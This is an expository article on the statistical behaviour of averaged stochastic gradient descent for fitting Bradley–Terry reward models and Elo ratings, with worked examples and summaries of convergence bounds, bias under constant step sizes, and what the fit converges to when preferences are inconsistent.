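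Averaging removes the noise of the optimisation, but not the sampling error of the exact fit or any bias in the labels. Suppose one label in ten is flipped at random in the example. A then wins 70 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the average converges to a gap of 0.85 instead of 1.10. Averaging more iterates only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise. If preferences drift, the average also mixes iterates fitted to old preferences with iterates fitted to new ones.

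### A guarantee for logistic regression

The Polyak–Juditsky theorem describes the limit as n grows. Bach proves bounds for a fixed number of comparisons, N, which the developer must know in advance. The algorithm uses the same step throughout the run,

γ = 1 / (2R²√N),

where R is an upper limit on the length of any feature difference z. It then returns the average of all the iterates. A longer run uses a smaller step, so this differs from a step that stays constant as the data grow. For an unknown N, the developer can restart the calculation each time the number of comparisons doubles, with a smaller step.

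The first bound holds however low the curvature is:

expected excess risk ≤ R²‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/√N + 1/(4√N),

where θ₀ is the starting point. Its proof follows the squared distance from the iterate to θ*:

1. One update changes the squared distance by −2γ times the product of the gradient and the displacement from θ*, plus at most γ²R².
2. Because the loss is convex, the expected value of that product is at least the excess risk of the current iterate. A poor iterate must therefore move closer to θ* on average, apart from the γ²R² term.
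3. Summing over the run limits the average excess risk of the iterates, since the squared distance cannot fall below zero.
4. Convexity also implies that the loss at the average iterate is no higher than the average loss of the iterates. The bound therefore applies to the averaged weights.

The second bound is of order R²/(μN), where μ is the lowest curvature at θ*. Ignoring constants, it is tighter than the first when μ is above R²/√N. The step size does not depend on μ, so the algorithm benefits from high curvature without the developer having to estimate it, a property Bach calls adaptivity.

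Proving the second bound is harder because the logistic loss flattens for large score gaps. Its curvature has no positive lower limit over all possible weights, so standard theorems for strongly convex losses do not apply. Restricting the weights to a bounded region and using the lowest curvature there would introduce a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the region, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound for the exact fit.

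Bach avoids this factor by using self-concordance, a property that limits how quickly the curvature can change. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score gap is p(1 − p), and its third derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), up to sign. The third derivative is never larger in magnitude than the second, so moving the gap by 1 changes the curvature by at most a factor of e. The curvature at θ* therefore constrains the curvature nearby.

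The total movement of the weights equals the step size times the sum of the gradients. Since the iterates stay within a bounded distance of θ* on average, the mean gradient over the run is of order 1/√N. Self-concordance keeps the gradient at the average iterate close to this mean, so its squared length is of order R²/N even where the curvature is low. Near θ*, a small gradient implies a small excess risk. If the gradient's length is at most 3μ/(4R), the excess risk is at most twice the gradient's squared length divided by μ, and is therefore of order R²/(μN).

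The theorem requires bounded features, gradients that are correct on average, and a minimum at finite weights. The last condition fails when some choice of weights predicts every label correctly. The labels do not have to follow the logistic model. If the three conditions hold, people may disagree or contradict themselves in any stable pattern, and the expected loss of the averaged weights still approaches the lowest in the model class.

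The printed constants are very loose. The second bound is

(R²/(μN)) × (5R‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + 15)⁴.

For the single pair, starting from zero, the first bound is about 1.46/√N and the second is about 940,000/N, so the second is smaller only above about 400 billion comparisons. The exact fit has an excess risk of about 1/(2N). Bach notes that the constants could be improved, and the bounds are a better guide to how the error scales than to its size.

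Even the scaling is hard to satisfy in high dimensions. The curvatures in d perpendicular directions add up to at most R²/4, so the lowest, μ, cannot exceed R²/(4d). With 4,096 features, μ is at most R²/16,384, and it can exceed R²/√N only if N is above 268 million. With 100,000 comparisons, the slower 1/√N guarantee applies. The average may do much better than this guarantee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its excess risk in large samples is about d/(2N), which doesn't depend on μ. Bach leaves open whether assuming a well-specified model would also improve the bound for finite N.

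### Early iterates and directions with low curvature

A plain average weights all iterates equally, so the influence of early iterates, which can be far from the target, fades slowly. In the single-pair example with N = 10,000, Bach's step is 0.005, and the iterate's error shrinks by a factor of e about every 1,070 comparisons. The early iterates pull the average about 0.10 below the true gap, while the exact fit has a standard error of 0.023. Because the step shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, longer runs do not reduce the shortfall relative to the standard error. The average converges at the right rate, but with a larger error than necessary.

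Tail averaging discards the early iterates and averages the rest. It is a special case of weighted averaging, which Carter and Kuchibhotla trace to work by Rakhlin and colleagues in 2012. Averaging only the last 5,000 iterates in the example reduces the effect of the starting point to about 0.002, but it raises the variance because the tail reflects mainly the noise in the last 5,000 labels. In large samples, keeping half the iterates doubles the variance, from 5.33/n to 10.67/n, while discarding only the first tenth raises it by 11 per cent. In the example, tail averaging still cuts the mean-square error roughly tenfold.

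Tail averaging works only if the iterate is close to the target when the tail starts. The next table shows the share of the initial error that remains in each estimate at different curvatures, after 100,000 comparisons with steps of k^(−0.6). The calculations assume that curvature is constant along the path. The last column is the standard error that the Polyak–Juditsky theorem gives for the average of all iterates.

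| How often the feature differs | Curvature | Last iterate | Average of all | Average of last half | Standard error from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison | 0.1875 | below 0.01% | 0.03% | below 0.01% | 0.007 |
| One in 10 | 0.01875 | 1% | 7% | 2% | 0.023 |
| One in 100 | 0.001875 | 63% | 72% | 66% | 0.073 |

If the initial error is 1.1, the starting point shifts the average of all iterates by about 0.07 in the second row, three times the theorem's standard error. Tail averaging removes most of this shift. In the third row, the shift is about 0.8, and no tail helps much because even the last iterate is still far from the target. The labels contain enough information to estimate this weight to within about 0.07, but the steps are too small to reach that accuracy in one pass.

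Preconditioning addresses this problem by multiplying the gradient by a matrix P_k, which enlarges the steps in directions with low curvature. Adaptive optimisers such as AdaGrad and RMSProp build this matrix from past gradients, so it changes during training and could disturb the average. To find how quickly P_k must settle, An and Huo split the average's error into three parts: the averaged gradient noise, the error from treating the gradient as linear, and a remainder that contains every explicit effect of P_k. With steps of order k^(−a), the remainder becomes negligible if (P_k H)⁻¹ stays bounded and its change at step k shrinks like k^(−β), with β above (a + 1)/2. For a = 2/3, this condition requires the changes to shrink faster than k^(−5/6).

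If a preconditioner is based on a running average that gives each new observation a weight of order 1/k, it changes by about 1/k per step and so passes the test. An and Huo prove this for modified versions of AdaGrad, RMSProp and the online Newton method, all of which leave the sandwich covariance unchanged. The Newton version also divides a factor in the bound on the remainder by the ratio of the highest to the lowest curvature. That ratio is 100 between the first and last rows of the table.

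The result doesn't cover the optimisers that practitioners normally use. The original RMSProp gives each new gradient a fixed weight, so its preconditioner keeps fluctuating. An and Huo treat it as a case that violates their condition. They also show that no proof from the same assumptions could lower the threshold. They leave open whether a real adaptive algorithm, in which the preconditioner and iterates influence each other, could tolerate a preconditioner that settles more slowly.

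### Confidence regions from a single pass

The average is approximately normal, so it can be reported with a confidence interval. For 1,000 comparisons of the single pair, the 95 per cent interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.073, or 0.14. In a real problem, the analyst must also estimate H and S. Estimating them after training requires storing the data and passing over it again, so statisticians have developed methods that update the estimates during training.

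The width of such an interval shrinks like 1/√n, but its stated probability becomes accurate much more slowly. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, construct a smooth one-dimensional loss for which the normal approximation has an error of exact order

n^(1/2 − a) + n^(a − 1).

The first term comes from the changing slope of the gradient, which shifts the average to one side. The second arises because the variance has not yet reached its limit. Larger values of a reduce the first term and increase the second. The best choice is a = 3/4, which gives a rate of n^(−1/4). At that rate, reducing the error in the stated probability tenfold, say from 5 percentage points to 0.5, takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, even when the variance is known.

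Estimating the variance from the same run is even harder. Belomestny and colleagues show that reducing both errors to ε across a class of problems takes at least order ε^(−6) comparisons, and that the lowest exponent occurs at a = 2/3. This limit applies to methods that use only the iterates and step sizes. A reward-model developer also has the features and labels, so the limit does not rule out a better estimate that uses them.

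Other methods compare several runs instead of estimating the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Online Learning and Stochastic Approximation* (2018) introduces HiGrad, which starts with one run and repeatedly splits it into threads that see different data. The spread of the threads' predictions gives a confidence interval, and the method takes no more computation than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

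Carter and Kuchibhotla apply a simpler method called HulC. For a 95 per cent interval, it splits the comparisons into five or six groups, runs averaged gradient descent separately on each, and reports the lowest and highest estimates of the weight. The interval misses the true weight only if all the estimates fall on the same side of it. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.125 per cent, for six groups and 6.25 per cent for five. Choosing five groups with probability 0.6 and six with probability 0.4 makes the overall probability of a miss exactly 5 per cent.

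This method needs neither the variance nor the rate of convergence, but each run has only a fifth or a sixth of the data, so the starting point matters more. In simulations on well-specified linear and logistic regression, Carter and Kuchibhotla found that stochastic gradient descent's performance depended heavily on its tuning parameters. They found no simple remedy and present their paper partly as a warning. Their finding fits the arithmetic above, in which the step size does not affect the average's large-sample variance but can greatly affect its error after a realistic number of comparisons.

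### A use on preference data

*Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020) applies averaged gradient descent directly to preferences. In each round, the algorithm receives a list of alternatives with known features and selects a small subset. It gets back either the winner or a full ranking of that subset, which they assume follows the Plackett–Luce model with a linear reward. Their main application is choosing among programs that solve logic problems, where running several in parallel shows which finishes first.

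The algorithm updates the weights after each round and uses their average across rounds as its estimate. It computes an upper confidence limit for each alternative's utility from the estimate's asymptotic normal distribution, then offers the alternatives with the highest limits. An alternative can be offered because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is still uncertain.

This way of choosing comparisons breaks an assumption behind the confidence limits. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues point out that each subset depends on all earlier outcomes, so the losses in different rounds are not independent. Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision Making via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, restore the conditions of the Polyak–Juditsky theorem in a related setting with two possible actions. Their algorithm usually takes the action that looks better, but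 takes the other with a small known probability. It divides each gradient by a multiple of the probability of the action taken, so the average gradient is the same as if both actions had been equally likely. The noise then has mean zero given the past, and the theorem applies to the averaged weights. The probability of taking the seemingly worse action must stay above zero because the algorithm divides by it.

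## What happens when the step size stays constant?

The guarantees for averaging require the step size to shrink as the data grow, but practitioners often keep it constant. A constant step leaves only one number to choose, and the influence of the starting point fades quickly. However, the iterates never settle, and with the logistic loss their average converges to a slightly wrong value, with an error roughly proportional to the step size.

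### Why the iterates keep moving

In the earlier single-pair example, A wins 75 per cent of comparisons and the true gap is 1.10. If the estimated gap is exactly right and the step size is 0.1, a win for A raises the estimate by 0.025 and a loss lowers it by 0.075. Wins are three times as common as losses, so the average change is zero, but every label still moves the estimate.

As before, each update shrinks the existing error slightly and adds label noise. With a constant step and a curvature h of 0.1875, these effects balance when the variance of the error is

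γ / (2 − γh) = 0.0505.

The standard deviation is 0.22, so the predicted probability typically ranges from about 0.71 to 0.79. This range is the same after a thousand comparisons as after a billion.

Each iterate depends only on the previous one and a fresh comparison, so the iterates form a Markov chain. With a constant step size, the update rule never changes. The chain's stationary distribution, which a further update leaves unchanged, describes its long-run behaviour.

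Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it exponentially fast. Their proof follows two runs that start at different points and use the same comparisons. In the single-pair example, both runs receive the same label, so the label cancels from the difference between them. The run with the higher score also has the higher predicted probability, so its update is lower and the two runs move closer together. Near the true gap, the difference between the runs halves about every 37 comparisons.

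The theorem applies only when the curvature of the loss has a positive lower bound. The logistic loss has no such bound, so the theorem covers logistic regression only if the weights stay within a bounded region.

### Squared loss has no lasting bias

For any loss, once the chain has reached its stationary distribution, its mean no longer changes, so the average gradient must be zero. With squared loss, the gradient is linear in the parameters, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the average parameters. The average parameters therefore minimise the expected loss, whatever the step size.

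For the single pair, squared loss can estimate the win probability directly, with the update θ ← θ + γ(t − θ). With a step size γ of 0.1, θ fluctuates around 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, and its long-run average is exactly 0.75.

Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, bound the error of this average after n observations. With a constant step of 1/(4R²), they show that

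expected excess risk ≤ (2/n) (s√d + R‖θ₀ − θ*‖)².

Here R limits the size of the features, d is their number and s measures the noise left at the minimum. The bound does not depend on the lowest curvature, so the rate holds even when the data contain little information about some directions. It also holds when the model is misspecified. For the single pair, starting from zero, the bound is 2.8/n, about 30 times the actual excess risk in large samples.

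However, squared loss cannot directly replace logistic loss in a reward model, because a linear fit to the labels can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, and its weights do not estimate Bradley–Terry score gaps.

### Logistic loss leaves a bias

Because the logistic function is curved, overestimating the gap leads to a weaker correction than underestimating it by the same amount. An estimate that is 0.22 too high makes the predicted probability 0.039 too high, while one that is 0.22 too low makes it 0.043 too low. The average estimated gap therefore ends up too high.

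To calculate the bias, write e for the error in the gap and expand the predicted probability around the true gap:

σ(1.10 + e) ≈ p + p(1 − p)e + ½p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)e².

The long-run average of the left-hand side must equal p, because the average gradient is zero. The mean of e² is about γ/2, so

mean of e ≈ (2p − 1)γ/4.

With p = 0.75 and γ = 0.1, the bias is 0.0125. The average of n iterates has a standard error of about √(5.33/n), which falls to 0.0125 at about 34,000 comparisons. After that, the bias is the larger error, and more data does not remove it.

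| Step size | Comparisons to cut the starting error by a factor of e | Standard deviation of the iterate | Bias of the average | Comparisons at which sampling error equals bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 533 | 0.07 | 0.00125 | 3.4 million |
| 0.1 | 53 | 0.22 | 0.0125 | 34,000 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 8,500 |

Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and a constant step size γ, the iterate fluctuates at a distance of order √γ from the minimiser. The mean of its stationary distribution differs from the minimiser by order γ.

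For linear reward models, the covariance formula implies that every weight has a long-run variance of about γ/2, whatever its curvature, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the step size γ is small. These fluctuations add up across features. With 4,096 features that each differ by about 1 between the two responses, and a step size of 0.0001, the score gap of a single pair fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the true gaps are also small, the bias inflates the averaged scores by about 5 per cent, which makes the predictions slightly overconfident.

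The bias also undermines confidence intervals. *A Statistical Online Inference Approach in Averaged Stochastic Approximation* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) proves that the average of the iterates is approximately normal around the mean of the stationary distribution, and builds intervals for that mean. With logistic loss, that mean differs from the true gap. More comparisons narrow the interval but don't remove the bias in its centre, so coverage gets worse. In the single-pair example, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true gap about 83 per cent of the time at 34,000 comparisons, and about 48 per cent at four times as many.

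### The average prediction is still right

Although the average score is biased, the average predicted probability is not. Adding up all n updates and rearranging gives an exact identity:

mean predicted probability = observed share of wins − (θ_n − θ₀)/(γn).

The last term goes to zero as n grows because the iterate stays bounded. After 10,000 comparisons at a step size of 0.1, the term is about 0.001, compared with a standard error of 0.004 for the observed share of wins. The mean prediction therefore converges to exactly 0.75. Averaging the scores and then converting that average to a probability gives 0.752 instead.

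For one pair, this suggests a simple correction, which is to average the probabilities and then convert the result to a score gap. The correction does not carry over directly to a model with shared features, where the zero average gradient only guarantees that predictions match outcomes on average after weighting each comparison by its feature difference. The prediction for an individual pair can still be biased.

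### Removing the leading bias

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a technique from numerical analysis, works for shared features too. Dieuleveut and colleagues run stochastic gradient descent with steps of γ and 2γ, average each run, and report

2 × (average with step γ) − (average with step 2γ).

Doubling the step size γ doubles the leading bias, so subtracting the average at 2γ from twice the average at γ cancels that bias and leaves one of order γ². In the example, the averages at γ and 2γ are too high by 0.0125 and 0.025, and 2 × 0.0125 − 0.025 = 0.

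If both runs use the same n comparisons, the label noise affects both averages almost equally, and the variance of the extrapolated estimate stays near 5.33/n. If each run gets its own n comparisons, the variance is about five times as large. In synthetic experiments, Dieuleveut and colleagues found that the extrapolated estimate got closer to the minimum than the ordinary average.

Bach and Moulines avoid the bias by making the gradient linear. They first run averaged gradient descent on n comparisons, with a step proportional to 1/√n, to get a rough estimate. They then replace the logistic loss with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at that estimate, and run averaged gradient descent on n more comparisons with a constant step. The excess risk is of order 1/n, and unlike Bach's faster bound for ordinary averaging, this guarantee does not depend on the lowest curvature.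 It applies only when n is at least (19 + 9R‖θ₀ − θ*‖)⁴, or about 700,000 comparisons per stage for the single pair. In their experiments, a version that kept updating the quadratic approximation worked best, but they had no proof that it converges.

### Elo ratings use the same algorithm

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959, and developers now also use it to rank language models. Each item i has a rating x_i. When item i beats item j, the update is

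x_i ← x_i + ησ(x_j − x_i) and x_j ← x_j − ησ(x_j − x_i).

The factor σ(x_j − x_i) is the predicted probability that j wins, so an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that this update is stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model with a constant step η. The parameters are a table of ratings, and the feature difference is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everyone else.

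In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit on the logistic scale is about 174 points. If a game can change a rating by at most 20 points, which is typical in chess, the step is about 0.115. Ignoring draws, the variance formula above then gives each rating a standard deviation of about 42 points, even if no player's strength ever changes.

*Elo Ratings and the Sports Model* (Aldous, 2017) reports simulations that cast doubt on the common claim that 30 matches are enough for accurate ratings. A simple calculation supports this doubt. If a new player faces only correctly rated opponents of similar strength, and each game can change the player's rating by at most 20 points, about 42 per cent of the initial error remains after 30 games. With a maximum of 40 points, about 17 per cent remains, but the rating fluctuates more.

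Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti bound the error of ratings averaged over n matches, after an initial period that the average leaves out. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that every true rating lies between −M and M. They also modify the algorithm to keep the estimated ratings within these limits. For N items, with high probability,

mean squared error per item ≤ (C e^(4M) / (λN)) × (η + (log N)² / (λn)).

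Here λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian for the match schedule, so it is small when the schedule has a bottleneck. The term in η does not shrink with more matches, so the whole bound goes to zero only if the organiser chooses a smaller step for a longer run. The bound is then within logarithmic factors of known bounds for the maximum likelihood estimate, provided the schedule has no bottleneck. The constants are loose, since e^(4M) is about 3,000 when M is 2.

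Elo converges much more slowly when few pairings link groups of players. Suppose N players form two equal groups, and only one pair can play across them. If every permitted pair is equally likely to play, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti estimate that good ratings take on the order of N³ matches, ignoring logarithmic factors. The connecting pair rarely plays, and each of its matches directly changes only two ratings. Scheduling that pair more often reduces the number of matches needed to order N. In simulations with two groups of 20 and a step size of 0.1, it also made the ratings converge much faster.

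Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, analyse ordinary Elo, which has no limits on the ratings, for players with fixed strengths who meet at random. They prove that the ratings approach a unique stationary distribution exponentially fast, and that the average absolute error per player is at most of order √η for a small step size η. Ratings can reach arbitrarily high values, but extreme ones are exponentially rare.

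The result about average predictions also holds for ordinary Elo. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that each player's predicted chance of winning the next match is exactly right on long-run average across opponents, weighted by how often the player meets them. The predictions can still be too high against some opponents and too low against others.

### The dispute over the stationary distribution

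Cortez and Tossounian credit Aldous with the first proof, in 2017, that Elo has a stationary distribution for any number of players. But Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, describe its existence as an open question, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They note that each match has finitely many possible outcomes, so ratings that start at zero can reach only a countable set of values. The standard theory for countable chains establishes a stationary distribution by showing that the chain is certain to return to a value it has reached, and nobody knows whether this is true of the ratings.

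Their observation is correct, but it does not rule out a stationary distribution. For example, if the squared-loss update starts from zero and uses a step of 1/2 for an evenly matched pair, the estimate after n labels is equally likely to be any multiple of 1/2ⁿ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. As n grows, the probability of each value goes to zero, but the distribution approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which a further update leaves unchanged.

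The proofs for Elo use this kind of convergence, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation, a stricter measure, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. It stays at its maximum in the example, and Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti explain that Elo does not converge in total variation either. To apply older theorems, they had to add artificial noise to the ratings and then show that the noise made little difference. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, proves a new inequality that makes the added noise unnecessary.

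These proofs settle the question when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Comparing two runs with the same results does not depend on true ratings, because the results cancel when one run's ratings are subtracted from the other's. The argument therefore also works for any other fixed set of win probabilities, provided the ratings are kept within fixed limits and the schedule connects all the items.

### When no ratings can reproduce the results

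Hamilton and colleagues study what Elo estimates when win probabilities do not follow from differences in ratings. They look for ratings at which the expected change is zero. For every item i, these satisfy

Σ_j Q_ij P_ij = Σ_j Q_ij σ(x_i − x_j),

where P_ij is the true probability that i beats j, and Q_ij is the probability that the schedule selects this pair. In other words, each item's expected number of wins must match the number that the ratings predict. Hamilton and colleagues prove that, if the schedule connects all the items, exactly one set of ratings satisfies this condition, up to a common shift. It is also the maximum likelihood fit. With a constant step, the ratings fluctuate near this point, and their average generally has a further bias that depends on the step.

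The fixed point depends on the schedule of who plays whom. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the win probabilities do not fit a set of ratings, at least two schedules lead to different fixed points. This happens with preference cycles, but also when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two probabilities would imply that A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Solving the equation for four schedules gives the following gaps.

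| Schedule | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| A and C never play | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| B and C never play | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| A and B never play | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If B and C never play each other, they get equal ratings, although B would beat C three out of four times. More matches under the same schedule would not correct this, because the ratings already predict every scheduled result accurately.

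## What does the fit converge to when no single reward function is true?

Even when people disagree or contradict themselves, so that no single reward function produced the labels, more comparisons bring the fit closer to a fixed target, the best-fitting reward. This assumes that the population of annotators and prompts stays stable. The target can rank responses differently than the majority would, or than their average welfare would, and it depends on which pairs annotators compared. Elo ratings similarly settle around a fixed point that depends on who plays whom, even when no set of ratings can reproduce the results.

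### The probabilities behind the data

Pukdee and colleagues start from the records in a preference dataset. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a randomly drawn record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The preference distribution is

ω(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

This is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. It exists only for pairs that occur in the data.

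A Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities exactly if and only if we can assign each response y a positive number h(y) so that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′). The score of y is then log h(y). If we multiply the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A, every h cancels, so the product must be 1.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model always fits if the winner and loser of each record are drawn independently, from one distribution of winners and one of losers for each prompt. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. A developer can meet the independence condition by generating good and bad responses separately. If the developer instead produces each winner by editing the loser, the two are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a sign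 that the model may be misspecified.

But dependence between winners and losers does not prove that the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. The converse of their theorem guarantees only that some other dataset with the same preference distribution has independent winners and losers. When a developer draws two responses and an annotator picks one, as in ordinary data collection, the winner and loser are generally dependent even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

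### Fitting finds the closest Bradley–Terry model

To see what the logistic loss measures, take one pair with true probability ω and predicted probability q. The expected loss is −ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q). Part of this is the entropy of the label, which is the loss of a model that predicts ω exactly. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(ω, q) = ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)).

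This divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, is zero when q equals ω and positive otherwise. Averaging over all comparisons gives the projection theorem of Pukdee and colleagues: the expected loss equals the average divergence between true and predicted probabilities, up to a fixed scaling factor and an added constant that doesn't depend on the scores. Minimising the loss therefore finds the member of the model class with the lowest average divergence, called the Kullback–Leibler projection of the preference distribution.

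If the class contains a reward function that reproduces ω, the minimum divergence is zero and the fit recovers the right probability for almost every comparison in the data. Otherwise, some divergence remains no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. Excess risk does not include this remainder, so the predicted probabilities can stay wrong even when a bound guarantees that excess risk goes to zero.

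The average weights each pair by its share of the annotators' comparisons, so a pair that nobody compares has no weight.

### A cycle of preferences

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The product of the odds is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 instead of 1, so no scores can reproduce these probabilities.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal and every predicted probability is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.693 nats per comparison, about 0.19 more than the label entropy of 0.500, and no choice of scores can reduce it.

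Now suppose 80 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, with 10 per cent on each of the other pairs. As at Elo's fixed point, each response's predicted number of wins must equal its expected number. C still wins half of its comparisons, so its score must lie midway between the other two. Writing g for the gap between A and B, the condition for A is

0.8σ(g) + 0.1σ(g/2) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.66.

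The solution is g ≈ 1.08, which ranks A above C and C above B.

| | True probability | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with 80/10/10 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C beats A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Unavoidable loss on the sampled pairs, in nats | | 0.19 | 0.085 |

The uneven design has the lower unavoidable loss, but its fitted scores contradict the majority on two of the three pairs. Ranking A above B above C would contradict the majority on only one pair and match 74 per cent of the labels in the uneven dataset, compared with 68 per cent for the fitted ranking. When no single reward function is true, the one that fits best may not rank best, even on the data it was fitted to.

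Disagreement between people alone cannot produce a cycle this strong. Anyone with a consistent ranking of the three responses agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". In a population of such people, the three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2, so they cannot all exceed two thirds. When all three equal two thirds, the unavoidable loss under equal sampling is only 0.057 nats. Probabilities of 0.8 require some people's own choices to form cycles, perhaps because they look at correctness in one pair, tone in another and length in the third.

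### Testing the projection on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on a synthetic problem with 16 items, where a small neural network defined the true scores. They compared labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model with labels that had added cycles. Each cycle added the same number of wins for A over B, B over C and C over A. Every item gained as many wins as it lost, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same although the probabilities changed. The table shows averages over five runs.

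| Comparisons | Score error, Bradley–Terry labels | Score error, labels with cycles | Probability error, Bradley–Terry labels | Probability error, labels with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The score error is the root-mean-square distance from the projection, and the probability error is the mean absolute difference from the true preference probability. With cycles, the scores approached the projection about as closely as they did without them. The final score errors, 0.098 and 0.073, differ by no more than the variation between runs. But with cycles the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, more than twice the error for Bradley–Terry labels.

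The experiment supports the mechanism, but it cannot show how large the remaining error is on human data, because Pukdee and colleagues chose the size of the cycles. Their construction also explains the uneven example above. When annotators compare A and B eight times as often as the other pairs, the cycle no longer adds equal numbers of wins and losses, so it moves the scores.

### From the compared pairs to other pairs

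The projection fits the pairs in the training data, but a reward model usually has to score other pairs. Pukdee and colleagues relate the training pairs to the test pairs with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two reward functions in the model class, the mean squared difference between their score gaps can be computed on the training pairs and divided by its value on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all choices of the two functions. If it is low, two reward functions can have nearly identical score gaps on the training pairs but very different ones on the test pairs.

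For example, suppose a feature differs in one training pair in a hundred but in every test pair, by the same amount each time. Connectivity is then at most 0.01, and an error in that feature's weight produces a root-mean-square error ten times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. For a leaderboard with one free score per item, connectivity reduces to the bottleneck eigenvalue of the comparison graph, up to a factor. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound inversely proportional to connectivity when the true reward is in the fitted class. In their synthetic tests, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but raising it did not guarantee good accuracy.

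They also trained a linear reward model on each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons per dataset and fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP contains preferences between online posts, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity, × 10⁻⁴ | Accuracy |
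|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest score gaps but the highest connectivity, and it beat both safety datasets. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that the gaps do not. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Connectivity should also equal 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet the measured value for UltraFeedback on its own test set was about 0.0009. Estimating the lowest ratio over thousands of feature directions from limited data may explain much of this discrepancy.

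A separate reward model labelled the test pairs, so the test measures how well each fit transfers to one fixed set of scores. It doesn't include preference cycles or disagreements among people.

### When people disagree about how much they care

Cycles are only one way for a shared reward to fail. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour A by 2 units, 40 per cent favour B by 6 units, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities. People in the larger group choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and those in the smaller group do so with probability σ(−6) = 0.002. Overall, A wins

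0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.529

of the comparisons. The fitted gap tends to log(0.529/0.471), or about +0.12 in favour of A. The mean utility difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favours B.

A single pair always fits a Bradley–Terry model, so the divergence here is zero and the predicted probability is exactly right. But the score gap is a poor estimate of the average utility difference, and even has the wrong sign, because the logistic function flattens when differences are large. If the smaller group favoured B by 12 units instead of 6, the mean difference would fall to −3.6, but the fitted gap would only move from 0.118 to 0.114, since those people already chose B almost every time.

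When preferences are weak compared with the noise in people's choices, the logistic function is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the fitted gap is close to the mean difference in utility. Dividing all the utilities in the example by ten gives a mean difference of −0.12 and a fitted gap of −0.114.

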